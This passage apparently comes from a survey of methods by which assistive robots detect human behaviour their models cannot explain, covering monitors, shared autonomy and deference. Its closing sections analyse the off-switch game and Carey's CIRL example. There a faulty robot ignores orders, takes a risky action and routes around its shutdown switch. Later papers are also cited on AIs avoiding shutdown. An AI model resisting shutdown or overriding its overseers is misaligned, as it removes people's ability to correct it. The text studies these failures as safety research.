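Another way to tolerate small errors is to check whether the model has predicted better or worse than a reference model so far, instead of whether it is exactly right. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and suggests random choice as a minimum standard. Its monitor scores both models' predictions at every step and computes an interval that, with high probability, contains the true average difference at every step. Once the interval excludes zero, the monitor reports which model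 has predicted better.

In tests on eight benchmark systems, the monitor needed between 33 and 54 observations on average to detect that a badly corrupted model, with likely transitions made unlikely and vice versa, was worse than a random choice among the possible next states. With mild noise instead, it could not distinguish the model from the true system within 1,000 observations in three of the eight cases. That is reasonable for an assistant, whose model always contains small errors. But 33 observations could be too many when a robot arm is already moving toward the wrong object.

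### Measurements from traffic

Recorded traffic is a more realistic test because the predictions concern drivers and pedestrians. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the cumulative sum test to the errors of two programs that predict where other road users will go. On three data sets, the errors fell into a low group and a high group, and the high group held between 6% and 42% of them. Prediction errors are large in a crowded city centre even when nothing unusual is happening. A threshold suited to motorways would therefore raise constant false alarms in the city, and raising it to suit the city would make the test slow to react on motorways.

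The monitor estimates which group the current error belongs to and adjusts both the comparison and the threshold. In simulations where the groups alternated in stretches, this cut the average worst-case delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps at a similar rate of false alarms. When the groups did not alternate, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps.

Guo and Su also measured how much longer detection takes when the form of the new behaviour isn't known in advance, as is normal with a missing objective. The delay was 8.2 steps when the monitor was given the distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps when it relied only on the assumption that errors would grow by some minimum amount. The false alarm rate was nearly the same in both cases, because it depends on the behaviour before the change.

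The researchers produced the changes by slightly altering recorded paths to mislead the prediction programs, so the results show how fast the monitor detects bad predictions, whatever their cause. Adapting to a high-error group is also risky for an assistant, because a person with an unlisted objective might look like someone in a difficult but familiar situation.

### When the person changes their mind

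A person may also drop one listed goal for another. If someone takes ten steps toward A and then turns toward B, a cumulative sum test against A would go off six steps later, even though the list is complete. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a kitchen robot that handles such changes. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions that might belong to the current recipe. If no subset is consistent with any of its recipes, it infers that the person has switched and looks for earlier actions that, together with the latest action, fit a new recipe.

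The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. The robot settled on the new recipe sooner than earlier methods did, including when the simulated cook made a mistake in 10% of steps. But the robot assumes its list of recipes is complete. If a cook were making something unlisted, it would conclude that they had changed their mind, perhaps repeatedly.

An assistant can separate the two cases by restarting its inference from the recent steps. If the person has switched to B, the surprise per step is only 0.13 nats under goal B, but if they have switched to C, it is at least 3.0 nats under every listed goal. Gradual drift is harder to recognise because the person's behaviour may match neither the old goal nor any other for a long time. A cumulative sum can still detect it, but a window that recalculates what is normal would adjust as the person drifts.

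### Counting only the errors that matter

All of these monitors give errors equal weight, whether or not they affect what the assistant does. If A and C both lie beyond the same door, predicting the wrong one makes no difference until the person has gone through it. Henzinger and colleagues therefore let the user give more weight to certain states and outcomes. In one of their examples, the model assigns a 90% probability to a system staying safe, when in fact the system always ends up in an unsafe state. Giving more weight to moves out of the supposedly safe region exposed the error sooner than weighting all moves equally, although the interval narrowed more slowly.

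Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure importance by regret, the difference between the reward of the best action in hindsight and that of the action the robot took. Raw rewards are hard to compare across situations. In one simulated scene, a robot car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move off, and hit it. In another, it only swerved too hard at a junction. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, so the collision looked slightly less serious. They therefore convert rewards into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann model:

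regret = highest P(action | what the people actually did) − P(action taken | what the people actually did)

On this scale, the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. With a real robot and a pedestrian, regret was 0.307 when a wrong prediction led to a collision, 0.053 when a wrong prediction did not affect the robot's route, and 0.078 when the prediction was correct.

From 96 simulated driving scenes, Nakamura and colleagues selected the 20 with the highest regret and the 20 with the largest prediction errors. The two sets overlapped by only 35%. Some of the large errors involved distant vehicles that the car never had to deal with. In a separate test, retraining the prediction program on the 20 highest-regret scenes out of 76 reduced the collision penalty in difficult situations from 10.8 to 3.8, compared with 7.2 for 20 scenes chosen at random. This comparison had only three difficult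 scenes.

Another detector in the study, which compares the reward the robot received with the reward it had predicted, flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the predicted rewards were wrong because they came from the same faulty predictions. Regret avoids this problem by using what the people actually did, but this means the robot can calculate it only afterwards. Nakamura and colleagues leave monitors that work during operation to future research.

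Regret also takes the robot's own reward as given. This is reasonable for a car that must reach its destination without hitting anyone, but an assistant's reward is the person's objective, which may be missing from the list. If the assistant is sure the objective is A and moves toward A, its action is the best one under A, so its regret is zero even while the person is trying to reach C. Regret would reveal the mistake only if the reward included something that doesn't depend on the inferred objective, such as collisions or the effort the person spends resisting the robot.

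## What else can make behaviour look unexplained

A monitor that gives more weight to important errors still doesn't show what caused them. Someone who keeps stepping toward C may want C, or they may want A but be clumsy, be new to the room, know that the direct route to A is blocked, or choose in some systematic way that the Boltzmann model leaves out. Each of these causes makes the model fit badly, and β, log loss and predictive checks measure only how badly it fits.

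### Three people with the same β

The Boltzmann formula shows why one β can't separate the causes. If a person makes n choices from the same options, the log of their joint probability under an objective θ is

log P(choices | θ, β) = β × (total value of the choices under θ) − n × log [ sum of exp(β × value) over the options ]

The last term doesn't depend on what the person did. The choices affect the estimate of β only through their total value, so any two sequences with the same total give the same estimate, regardless of which poor options the person took or when.

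Under goal A in the running example, a step toward A is worth log 16 (about 2.77), a step toward B is worth log 2 (about 0.69), and any other step is worth nothing. Three people each take twenty steps:

| Person | toward A | toward B | toward C | away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, moves clumsily | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Wants A and also something near C | 11 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Wants A, but goes wrong for the first nine steps | 11 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

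Each total is 30.5, and the best-fitting β under goal A is 0.44 for all three.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a misspecified hypothesis space from a misspecified Boltzmann model, but the belief over objectives offers some further evidence. In one of their illustrations, a person imperfectly demonstrated keeping a cup near the table, and the right weights still got a high probability, at a moderately high β. So noise around a listed objective tends to leave one candidate more probable than the rest, whereas an unlisted preference usually leaves the belief almost flat. But a very clumsy person also pushes β toward 0, which flattens the belief too.

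### Why behaviour alone does not separate preferences from biases

A more detailed model of how people choose would help, but the assistant cannot learn one from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule giving the person's action in every situation. Even if the assistant knows the whole policy, any reward function is compatible with it, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

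Choosing the simplest pair of preferences and planning method may not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that several absurd pairs are nearly as short as possible. In one, the person wants nothing and simply acts this way. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else. There is also a pair about as long as the true one in which the person has the opposite preferences but plans as if those preferences were reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine.

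An assistant that allowed every possible planner would therefore never find anything unexplained. It could account for five steps toward C by combining goal A with a bias toward walking to C. Behaviour can only be unexplained relative to some assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share some of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

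Knowing how a person reached a decision can help identify their objective when the decision alone doesn't. In one poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we might be able to tell from the code which calculation she had made, provided we knew what the variables stood for. Doing the same for a human brain is much harder.

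Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested which assumptions are enough to recover rewards. They simulated twelve kinds of people, some short-sighted, overconfident or prone to nearby temptations, in grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, and used a neural network as the planner. The table gives the reward obtained by acting on the inferred objective, as a share of the maximum:

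| Assumption about the person | Average reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Plans optimally | 67.0% |
| Follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Plans consistently, with known rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Plans consistently and close to optimally | 86.4% |
| Plans consistently | 2.6% |

The version in the bottom row recovered almost no reward but predicted actions best. For an unbiased person in new grid worlds, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, against 62.0% for the version with known rewards. It could not distinguish a person who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative. An assistant with a flexible human model can therefore have a low log loss and the wrong objective. Using a network instead of an exact planner also reduced the share of reward recovered for the unbiased person, from 98.1% to 86.9% when the network was trained on known rewards.

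### How much a wrong human model costs

Every practical assistant relies on a human model that is partly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors are harmless when inferring a reward function from behaviour. It accepts an inferred reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one or, by a looser standard, has the same best policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) replace this yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, from 0 for identical rankings to 1. By this measure, the Boltzmann model keeps the error below a given limit only if people act exactly as it predicts for some reward within that limit of their true one. A wrong value of β, the model's rationality parameter, causes no error because it only multiplies the reward by a constant.

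Other small errors can do much more damage. Suppose an assistant assumes that a person values a reward one step away at 95% of its immediate value, but the true figure is 94%. One possible reward function adds 950 for entering a certain room and subtracts 1,000 one step later. At 95%, the two amounts cancel, so they don't affect the predicted behaviour and the assistant has no evidence against them. At 94%, entering the room has a net value of 10, which may outweigh everything else the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the assumed and true percentages are, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a distance they consider very large. The same is true of small errors in the assistant's model of what each action leads to.

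Slightly misjudging the behaviour itself can be just as serious. A person with a faint liking for A might step toward it 26% of the time, and one with a faint dislike 24%, so a two-point error is enough to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that if every reward is possible, every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this problem. So when β is near 0, an assistant has reason to doubt even whether the person likes or dislikes what its leading objective favours.

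Hong and colleagues, who bounded the reward error by the error in the human model, are more optimistic. For a person who discounts the future differently than the assistant assumes, they limit the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour to

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount rates ÷ [ (1 − assumed rate) × (1 − true rate) ]

The limit shrinks as the two rates get closer, but it can still be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and rates of 0.90 and 0.91, it is about 11 nats, whereas even someone who always takes the same action diverges from random choice among five options by only 1.6 nats.

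The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more informative. In three grid worlds, the only unknown was the size of the reward at the goal, and the simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated a 30% chance of slipping. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the error in the human model. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling craft to a landing pad. There, the unknown was the pad's position. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play a version of the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The reward error fell as the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-optimal player toward the program that imitated real players.

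Skalse and Abate object that the earlier bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They also object to its requirement that behaviour be strongly log-concave, which roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because better human models helped when the assistant had to infer one number whose true value was within the range it considered, while the pessimistic theorems allow for every possible reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. A smaller hypothesis space can therefore make inference less sensitive to a wrong human model, but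 it is also more likely to lack what the person wants.

### Beginners and unavailable options

Most models of human behaviour assume that a person's habits stay fixed. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a beginner in a 5 by 5 grid world with 25 candidate rewards, each with a starting probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an assistant that assumed the beginner's habits were fixed gave the correct reward a probability barely above 4%. Single attempts were least informative at the start and became more informative as the beginner's behaviour approached what the assistant expected.

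Modelling the person as a learner mostly solved the problem, even when some details were wrong. One setting of the learning rule could range from 0 to 1. When its true value was 0.5, the correct reward received at least 20% for any assumed value up to 0.8. A beginner's changes in behaviour can also be informative. Someone who presses a button, gets an apple and presses it again probably likes apples, even if the button had no effect on the outcome.

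The assistant can also be wrong about what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

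The error is in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over the available options. In the running example, if a chair blocks every step toward A, a person who wants A has to go around by way of C. If the assistant doesn't know about the chair, the anytime-valid test with a threshold of 100 raises an alarm at the third step, as before. If the assistant removed the blocked step from the options, each step toward C would have a probability of 0.25 under goal A, compared with one third for random choice among the three remaining options, and the test would need 17 steps to raise an alarm.

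Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with patches of lava. When both lists contained the best option, a robot whose list was too short tended to be overconfident, and one whose list was too long tended to be underconfident. On average, these two errors did no harm. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the robot's list with the person's turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

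The worst losses occurred when the lists only partly overlapped and the person lacked the best option, and they could be ten times the largest loss in the milder cases. The person's best available choice may be the worst one on the robot's list, which pushes the robot toward the opposite of the true reward. If the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list, the mistake is obvious, and Freedman and colleagues recommend switching to a safe default. This can't happen when the list's only error is that it includes options the person doesn't have.

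### When a missing objective looks explained

A missing objective can also produce no misfit. Suppose the person in the running example wants D, an unlisted place beyond A. Until they pass A, every step toward D is also a step toward A, which has a probability of 0.80 under goal A. The log loss is 0.22 nats per step, well below the 0.71 expected from someone who wants A, so the person seems to be walking to A unusually efficiently. Neither test raises an alarm before they pass A. If they pass it after ten steps, and further steps count as moving away, the cumulative sum test raises its alarm three steps later and the anytime-valid test eleven steps later. By then the assistant may already have acted on the wrong goal. Something similar happened with a real robot arm when people protecting their clothes from coffee also happened to avoid the laptop.

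The running example also shows how much a richer hypothesis space can slow detection. With only A and B on the list, a person who alternates between steps toward C and steps away triggers the anytime-valid test at the third step. If the list also includes goal C and a goal in the fourth direction, each giving 80% to steps in its own direction and dividing the rest equally among the others, any single step looks well explained. The best listed goal gives each pair of steps a probability of 0.80 × 0.067, or about 0.053, while random choice gives it 0.0625. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of only 1.17 every two steps and takes 60 steps to reach 100. A test designed for this alternating pattern would need only six steps, but its designer would have to anticipate the pattern.

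When a person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, a single extra feature can hide the misfit completely. In the earlier example, where a push could go down or sideways, the sideways part looked wasted because the robot's only feature was distance to the table. If the robot also had a feature that responds to sideways movement, only one push would produce any given pair of feature changes. The actual push would therefore be the smallest one with that effect, and β̂ would be infinite whatever the person meant. Bobu and colleagues computed β̂ separately for each feature, which avoids this extreme case. An even more extreme hypothesis space contains the absurd reward for doing exactly what the person does, which fits any behaviour.

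### Observations that could tell the causes apart

The causes should have different effects when the assistant sees more than one task:

| Cause | In other situations | Direction of errors | On a task with a known objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing objective | Misfit wherever that objective matters | Consistent | Good fit |
| Clumsiness | Misfit everywhere | Scattered | Poor fit |
| Wrong model of choice | Misfit wherever the bias applies | Consistent | Poor fit if the bias applies |
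| Still learning | Misfit shrinks with practice | Changes over time | Poor fit at first |
| Wrong list of options | Misfit where the options differ | Consistent around the obstacle | Good fit if the list is right |

Researchers have tested only parts of these model predictions. Bobu and colleagues' combined demonstrations showed that repetition can help with real people, but Giles and Chan found the improvement with practice only in simulation. Relying on repetition also assumes that people plan the same way each time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without this assumption, even observing a person in many tasks may not separate preferences from biases.

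The direction of a person's errors can distinguish clumsiness from the other causes, but a bias and a missing objective may both produce errors in a consistent direction. In simulation, Kurečka and colleagues' wind monitor used the direction of errors, but the task did not require distinguishing between rival explanations.

A task with a known goal would help with that decision. If an assistant asks the person to walk to A and they take five steps straight there, those steps are 336 times as probable at β = 1 as at β = 0. General clumsiness then becomes a poor explanation for their earlier steps toward C. Shah and colleagues used known tasks to learn simulated people's biases, not to detect missing objectives. They warn that people may use different mental shortcuts in different tasks, so good performance on the known task doesn't rule out a bias on the other.

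A direct question could reveal an objective that no one had listed, but Merker and colleagues tested only questions about features the robot already had. Answers can also mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which what people said about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

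## Handing back control, ignoring the input or acting cautiously

An assistant usually has to act before it knows why a person's behaviour seems unexplained. The right action depends on how likely its best guess is to be correct and how bad a mistake would be.

### When to act, ask or hand back

Suppose that correct help is worth 1, wrong help is worth −5, and handing back control is worth 0. The assistant can also ask a question, which subtracts 0.2 from the payoff and always reveals whether its guess is right. It then helps if the guess is right and hands back control if it is wrong. Let q be the probability that the person's objective is on the list and the assistant has identified it correctly.

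| Choice | Average value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Act | q − 5(1 − q) = 6q − 5 | q is above 0.96 |
| Ask | q − 0.2 | q is between 0.2 and 0.96 |
| Hand back control | 0 | q is below 0.2 |

The middle range is wide because making a mistake is much worse than asking a question. If the assistant can't ask, it should act whenever q is above 0.83.

The thresholds change when waiting is dangerous. Suppose a pot is about to boil over, so that handing back control is worth −2, and the delay raises the penalty for asking to 1. The assistant should act if q is above 0.67, hand back control if q is below 0.33, and ask otherwise. If the penalty is 1.5 or more, asking is never worthwhile, and the assistant should act whenever q is above one half.

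The ordinary posterior is a poor estimate of q because it is calculated as if the objective must be listed. After five steps toward C, the assistant in the running example is 99% sure of A, so it would act. With the random-movement catch-all described earlier, which starts at 5%, its belief in A falls to 26% after two steps and 7% after three, so it would ask at first and hand back control from the third step. If the person took two steps toward A instead, the belief would reach 98%, which is enough to act. The table omits the option of watching one more step, which may have a smaller downside than asking a question.

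### Sharing control according to confidence

In shared autonomy, the robot can hand back part of the control to the person. Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), developed by Zurek and colleagues, sets the robot's share of control by how well the best objective on its list explains the person's commands. Each objective is a cost function, so the list can include skills such as pouring as well as places to reach.

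For each objective, the robot works out the excess cost of the movement so far. This is the cost already incurred, plus the cost of the best way to finish from here, minus the cost of the best path from the start. A person who has moved perfectly toward that objective has an excess cost of zero. The confidence is then

β̂ = t × k ÷ [2 × (λ + excess cost)]

where t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions in the robot's action, and λ is a positive constant. Small errors add up over a long movement, and the factor t corrects for this. The constant λ comes from a prior that favours low values of β. Without it, a perfectly efficient first step would make β̂ infinite. The robot picks the most probable objective and blends its own command with the person's:

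person's share of control = min(1, 1/β̂)

Suppose that k = 2 and λ = 1. After ten steps with an excess cost of 1, β̂ is 5 and the person keeps 20% of the control. If the excess cost is 4, the person keeps 50%, and if it is 19, the person keeps all of it. If the person moves perfectly, β̂ equals the number of steps, so the robot takes over gradually and has half the control after two steps and 80% after five. Because β̂ again depends on the units of cost, the designer has to scale the costs so that β̂ = 1 is a sensible point for the robot to start helping.

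A simpler rule would base the robot's share of control on its belief. With two goals, Zurek and colleagues' version gives the robot a share of 2 × belief − 1, so an assistant that is 99% sure of A would have 98% of the control while the person tried to reach C. On the path to an unknown third goal described earlier, this rule left the person with no control, whereas CASA would have left them in full control because its confidence in both known goals stayed low. Other rules based only on the normalised belief would also have helped with the wrong goal.

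Zurek and colleagues then ran a study with 11 people, most with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, the participants steered a simulated arm from a keyboard. They moved it to a known goal and to an unknown goal, and poured from a cup at an unknown place. The study compared CASA with no assistance and with policy blending, in which the robot took more control as the arm got closer to the predicted goal.

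On the two unknown tasks, participants pressed fewer keys with CASA than with policy blending (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the path they had been asked to follow (p = 0.005). Their results were about the same as with no assistance, as expected if the robot left them in control. On the known goal, CASA did about as well as policy blending and better than no assistance. Policy blending produced the smoothest movements on the pouring task, apparently because it forced people to a wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

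If β̂ is below a threshold for every listed objective, the robot asks for demonstrations. Participants gave five for each unknown task. The robot used them to learn a cost function by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person values from what they do, and added this function to the list. When people repeated the tasks, the simple reaching task and the pouring task both took less effort than without assistance. Reaching was no more accurate, but the movements in the pouring task were more efficient.

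Zurek and colleagues point out that a very erratic person with a known goal could look like someone with a new goal. CASA would then withdraw its help from someone who may need it badly. Handing back control is worth 0 in the decision example only if the person can manage alone, and some people who use a wheelchair-mounted arm can't.

### Struggling against the robot

Without such a safeguard, the arm can get stuck, as it did between the notepad and the drawer. Jonnavittula and Losey present this as a single illustration and did not measure how often it happens. The arm follows a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's. If the two commands have equal speeds in opposite directions, the arm stops when the person and the robot each have half of the control, and it moves in the robot's direction when the robot has more.

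Their own method doesn't need a list of goals. It trains a program to tell the person's past movements from distorted copies of them, and gives the robot less control when the current movement doesn't resemble the past ones. They tested it on a real arm with a simulated user, after five demonstrations of opening a drawer. When the user reached for something else, the robot gave back control, and the task took no more effort than it did without assistance. However, the program detects unfamiliar movements, so the robot might also withdraw help from someone who takes a new route to a familiar goal.

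In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm an incomplete list of possible goals can do. Eighteen people used a joystick to guide a real robot arm to an object behind and between two others. In one condition, the robot's list included only the two objects in front. People did significantly worse with this robot than with no assistance. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when they worked alone, and nobody preferred this form of help. One participant thought the robot was in an infinite loop because it kept switching between the two listed objects. The researchers had designed the task to be easy without help and hard with the wrong list, so the result doesn't show how common such harm is.

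The participants could still win because the robot's share of control never exceeded 80%. Steering against the robot also lowered its confidence, which Belsare and colleagues calculated for each object as

confidence = 0.3 × agreement between the two commands + 0.7 × exp(−distance to the object)

Agreement ranges from −1 to 1 for full-strength commands, so a person right next to a listed object could lower the confidence from 1 to 0.4 by steering directly away from it. The formula ignores the person's earlier actions, so someone who had been resisting for a long time would have no more effect than someone who had just started.

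The same study tested vision-only shared autonomy (VOSA), which builds the list of goals from a camera on the robot's wrist. On the task with the hidden object, people were faster and needed less input with VOSA than with the incomplete list. On the task where the list was complete, they took about 10% longer on average with VOSA than with the list. VOSA avoids some gaps in the list but can't detect the ones that remain. It adds only what the camera recognizes as objects, so it would still miss a wish to pour something or to keep the arm away from one's body. Three of the 18 participants preferred no assistance on every task, even with a complete list, so the value of handing back control differs from person to person.

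### Letting the person see the robot's guess

People could step in sooner if they could see what the robot had inferred. The shortest path often doesn't reveal this, because several objects may lie in nearly the same direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, therefore have the robot choose movements that both approach the inferred goal and point clearly to it. They measure clarity as

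legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log [ highest P(movement | another listed goal) ]

The probabilities come from a Boltzmann model of how the user would move. For each possible movement, the robot adds a multiple of this score to a measure of how close the movement brings it to the goal, then picks the movement with the highest total.

In a simulation with two goals close together, 20 participants tried to identify which goal the robot had guessed. Halfway through the task, they were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, which is about chance, and in 96% and 99% of trials with two strengths of the new legible movement method. Fifteen people then used a real robot arm. Legible movement reduced their joystick input by 27%, but tasks took 12% longer because the paths were less direct.

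Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, which are the main danger when an objective is missing. A clear movement toward A would at least show a person who wants C that something is wrong. But their robot took more control as its belief rose and as it approached the inferred goal. With their settings, if the robot were 99% confident and close to that goal, the person would have only 21% of the control. The person would see the mistake but find it hard to correct, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Combining legible movement with a share of control based on β̂ might avoid this, but they did not try it.

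### Ignoring a correction or obeying an order

A push or an order is both a request for something now and evidence about what the person will want later, so a robot can comply with it while leaving its estimate of the person's objective unchanged. This makes two apparently opposite responses to unexplained input compatible. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm learns little from a push that its features can't explain, while the robot that Milli and colleagues studied becomes obedient if its features can't explain a person's orders.

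Discarding a correction is defensible if the correction was probably an accident or a side effect, the current plan is harmless, and the person can easily try again. It becomes harder to defend as the corrections continue. If a person keeps pushing a robot's arm away from her body and it returns to the same path every time, the robot has plenty of evidence that something is wrong.

Obedience makes the most sense when the order specifies exactly what to do, the person can see the relevant facts, and the result can be undone. It also makes sense in emergencies when the person knows more than the machine. Milli and colleagues give the example of an owner who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going too fast in snow. The car should let her, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

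The right response to a poor fit depends on its cause. Milli and colleagues show that a robot with the right features eventually gains most from disobeying when the person gives many bad orders, but disobeying can do harm if the robot lacks a feature. A robot that can't tell which case it is in should prefer the response whose mistakes are easier to undo.

### Planning for the worst listed objective

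An assistant that keeps control can still act cautiously by choosing a plan that would be acceptable under many objectives. In one method, inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and as reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot thought only about grass and paving. The written reward then gives no information about flower beds, so driving over them might be harmless or very bad. A risk-averse robot picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across the possible rewards, so it goes around the flower beds.

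This protects the designer's flowers only because the robot can tell a flower bed from grass. Its hypothesis space already includes objectives that care about the difference. The next example shows what happens when an objective is missing. The robot's list contains A and B, and waiting between them would block the way to C:

| Plan | Person wants A | Person wants B | Person wants C |
|---|---|---|---|
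| Go to A | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Wait between A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −5 |
| Stop and keep clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that is 99% sure the person wants A and maximises the average outcome goes to A. A risk-averse robot with the same list of possible goals waits between A and B, because the worst outcome there for any goal on the list is 0.2. If the person wants C, waiting there is as bad as going to A. The robot would stop and keep clear only if its list included C or its designer had chosen that fallback separately.

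Planning for the worst case can also mean rejecting a useful plan because of a very improbable hypothesis. A designer might therefore have the robot ignore any objective with a probability below some threshold, such as 5%. After five steps toward C, such a robot would ignore B and go to A, so it would stop being cautious just as it became confident in the wrong objective.

A better fallback is an action that is acceptable whatever the person wants, even if their objective is outside the assistant's hypothesis space. Stopping often works, but a robot arm that stops while holding a tilted cup will keep pouring.

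### Whether the assistant will let a person stop it

All of these responses assume that the assistant accepts a person's decision to take over. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot that maximises value for a person would accept that decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know, and let being switched off be worth 0.

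If the person always decides correctly, waiting gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, this is at least as good as acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the decision example, U is 1 with probability q and −5 otherwise, so waiting is worth q and acting is worth 6q − 5. Waiting therefore gains 5(1 − q) over acting, which is 0.05 at q = 0.99. The assistant in that example stopped asking once q exceeded 0.96 because the gain then fell below 0.2, the penalty for asking a question.

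Even modest human error can outweigh such a small gain. If the robot is 99% sure of its action and expects the person to decide wrongly a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 5 × 0.1, or about 0.89, compared with 0.94 for acting, so the robot would bypass the person. This can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an assistant that is 99% sure of A because C is missing from its list would reason the same way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such misspecified models to future work.

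*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes a robot ignore a person's orders. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a person and a robot share an objective that only the person knows. In the example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Because both values are above 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

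The true objective is missing from the faulty robot's hypothesis space whenever θ is 1. This happens 5% of the time and loses the person an average of 2.5, which is more than they can gain in all the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot chooses whether to obey it, because carrying on is better under both of its hypotheses.

Carey then considers a robot that is hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. This works until the faulty robot finds a route that avoids the place where the switch can stop it. A large reward for shutting down would make even a sound robot shut down instead of doing its job. Setting the reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect removes that problem, but then even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch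 would make the robot avoid it.

Carey also objects to Milli and colleagues' obedience check. If a robot confuses a good action with a bad one, it can predict every order during the trial and still perform the bad action afterwards.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, defends a weaker form of deference. Corrigibility means letting people correct or stop the system. A household robot that asked for approval before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless, so a good assistant will sometimes act without asking. The essay also finds that robots that fail the strict test usually pause or become more cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected. In one example, a robot with 99 rounds left ignores an order to shut down, but only so that it can propose a different action. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down"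 restores its reason to obey.

This is a reasonable reply for robots whose uncertainty is roughly right, but it doesn't address Carey's example, in which the faulty robot has no doubt about the action. In a comment, a co-author of the essay concedes that a system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream might dismiss a request for chocolate as a bias. The co-author also points out that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, but an objective can be missing without a programming mistake, because designers can't list everything a person might want.

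Later work gives further reasons not to rely on uncertainty alone. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a system might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring to people would teach it their actual preferences. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that an assistant will defer to a person who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain. Its analysis assumes that both sides know the same prior, which it describes as unlikely in practice.

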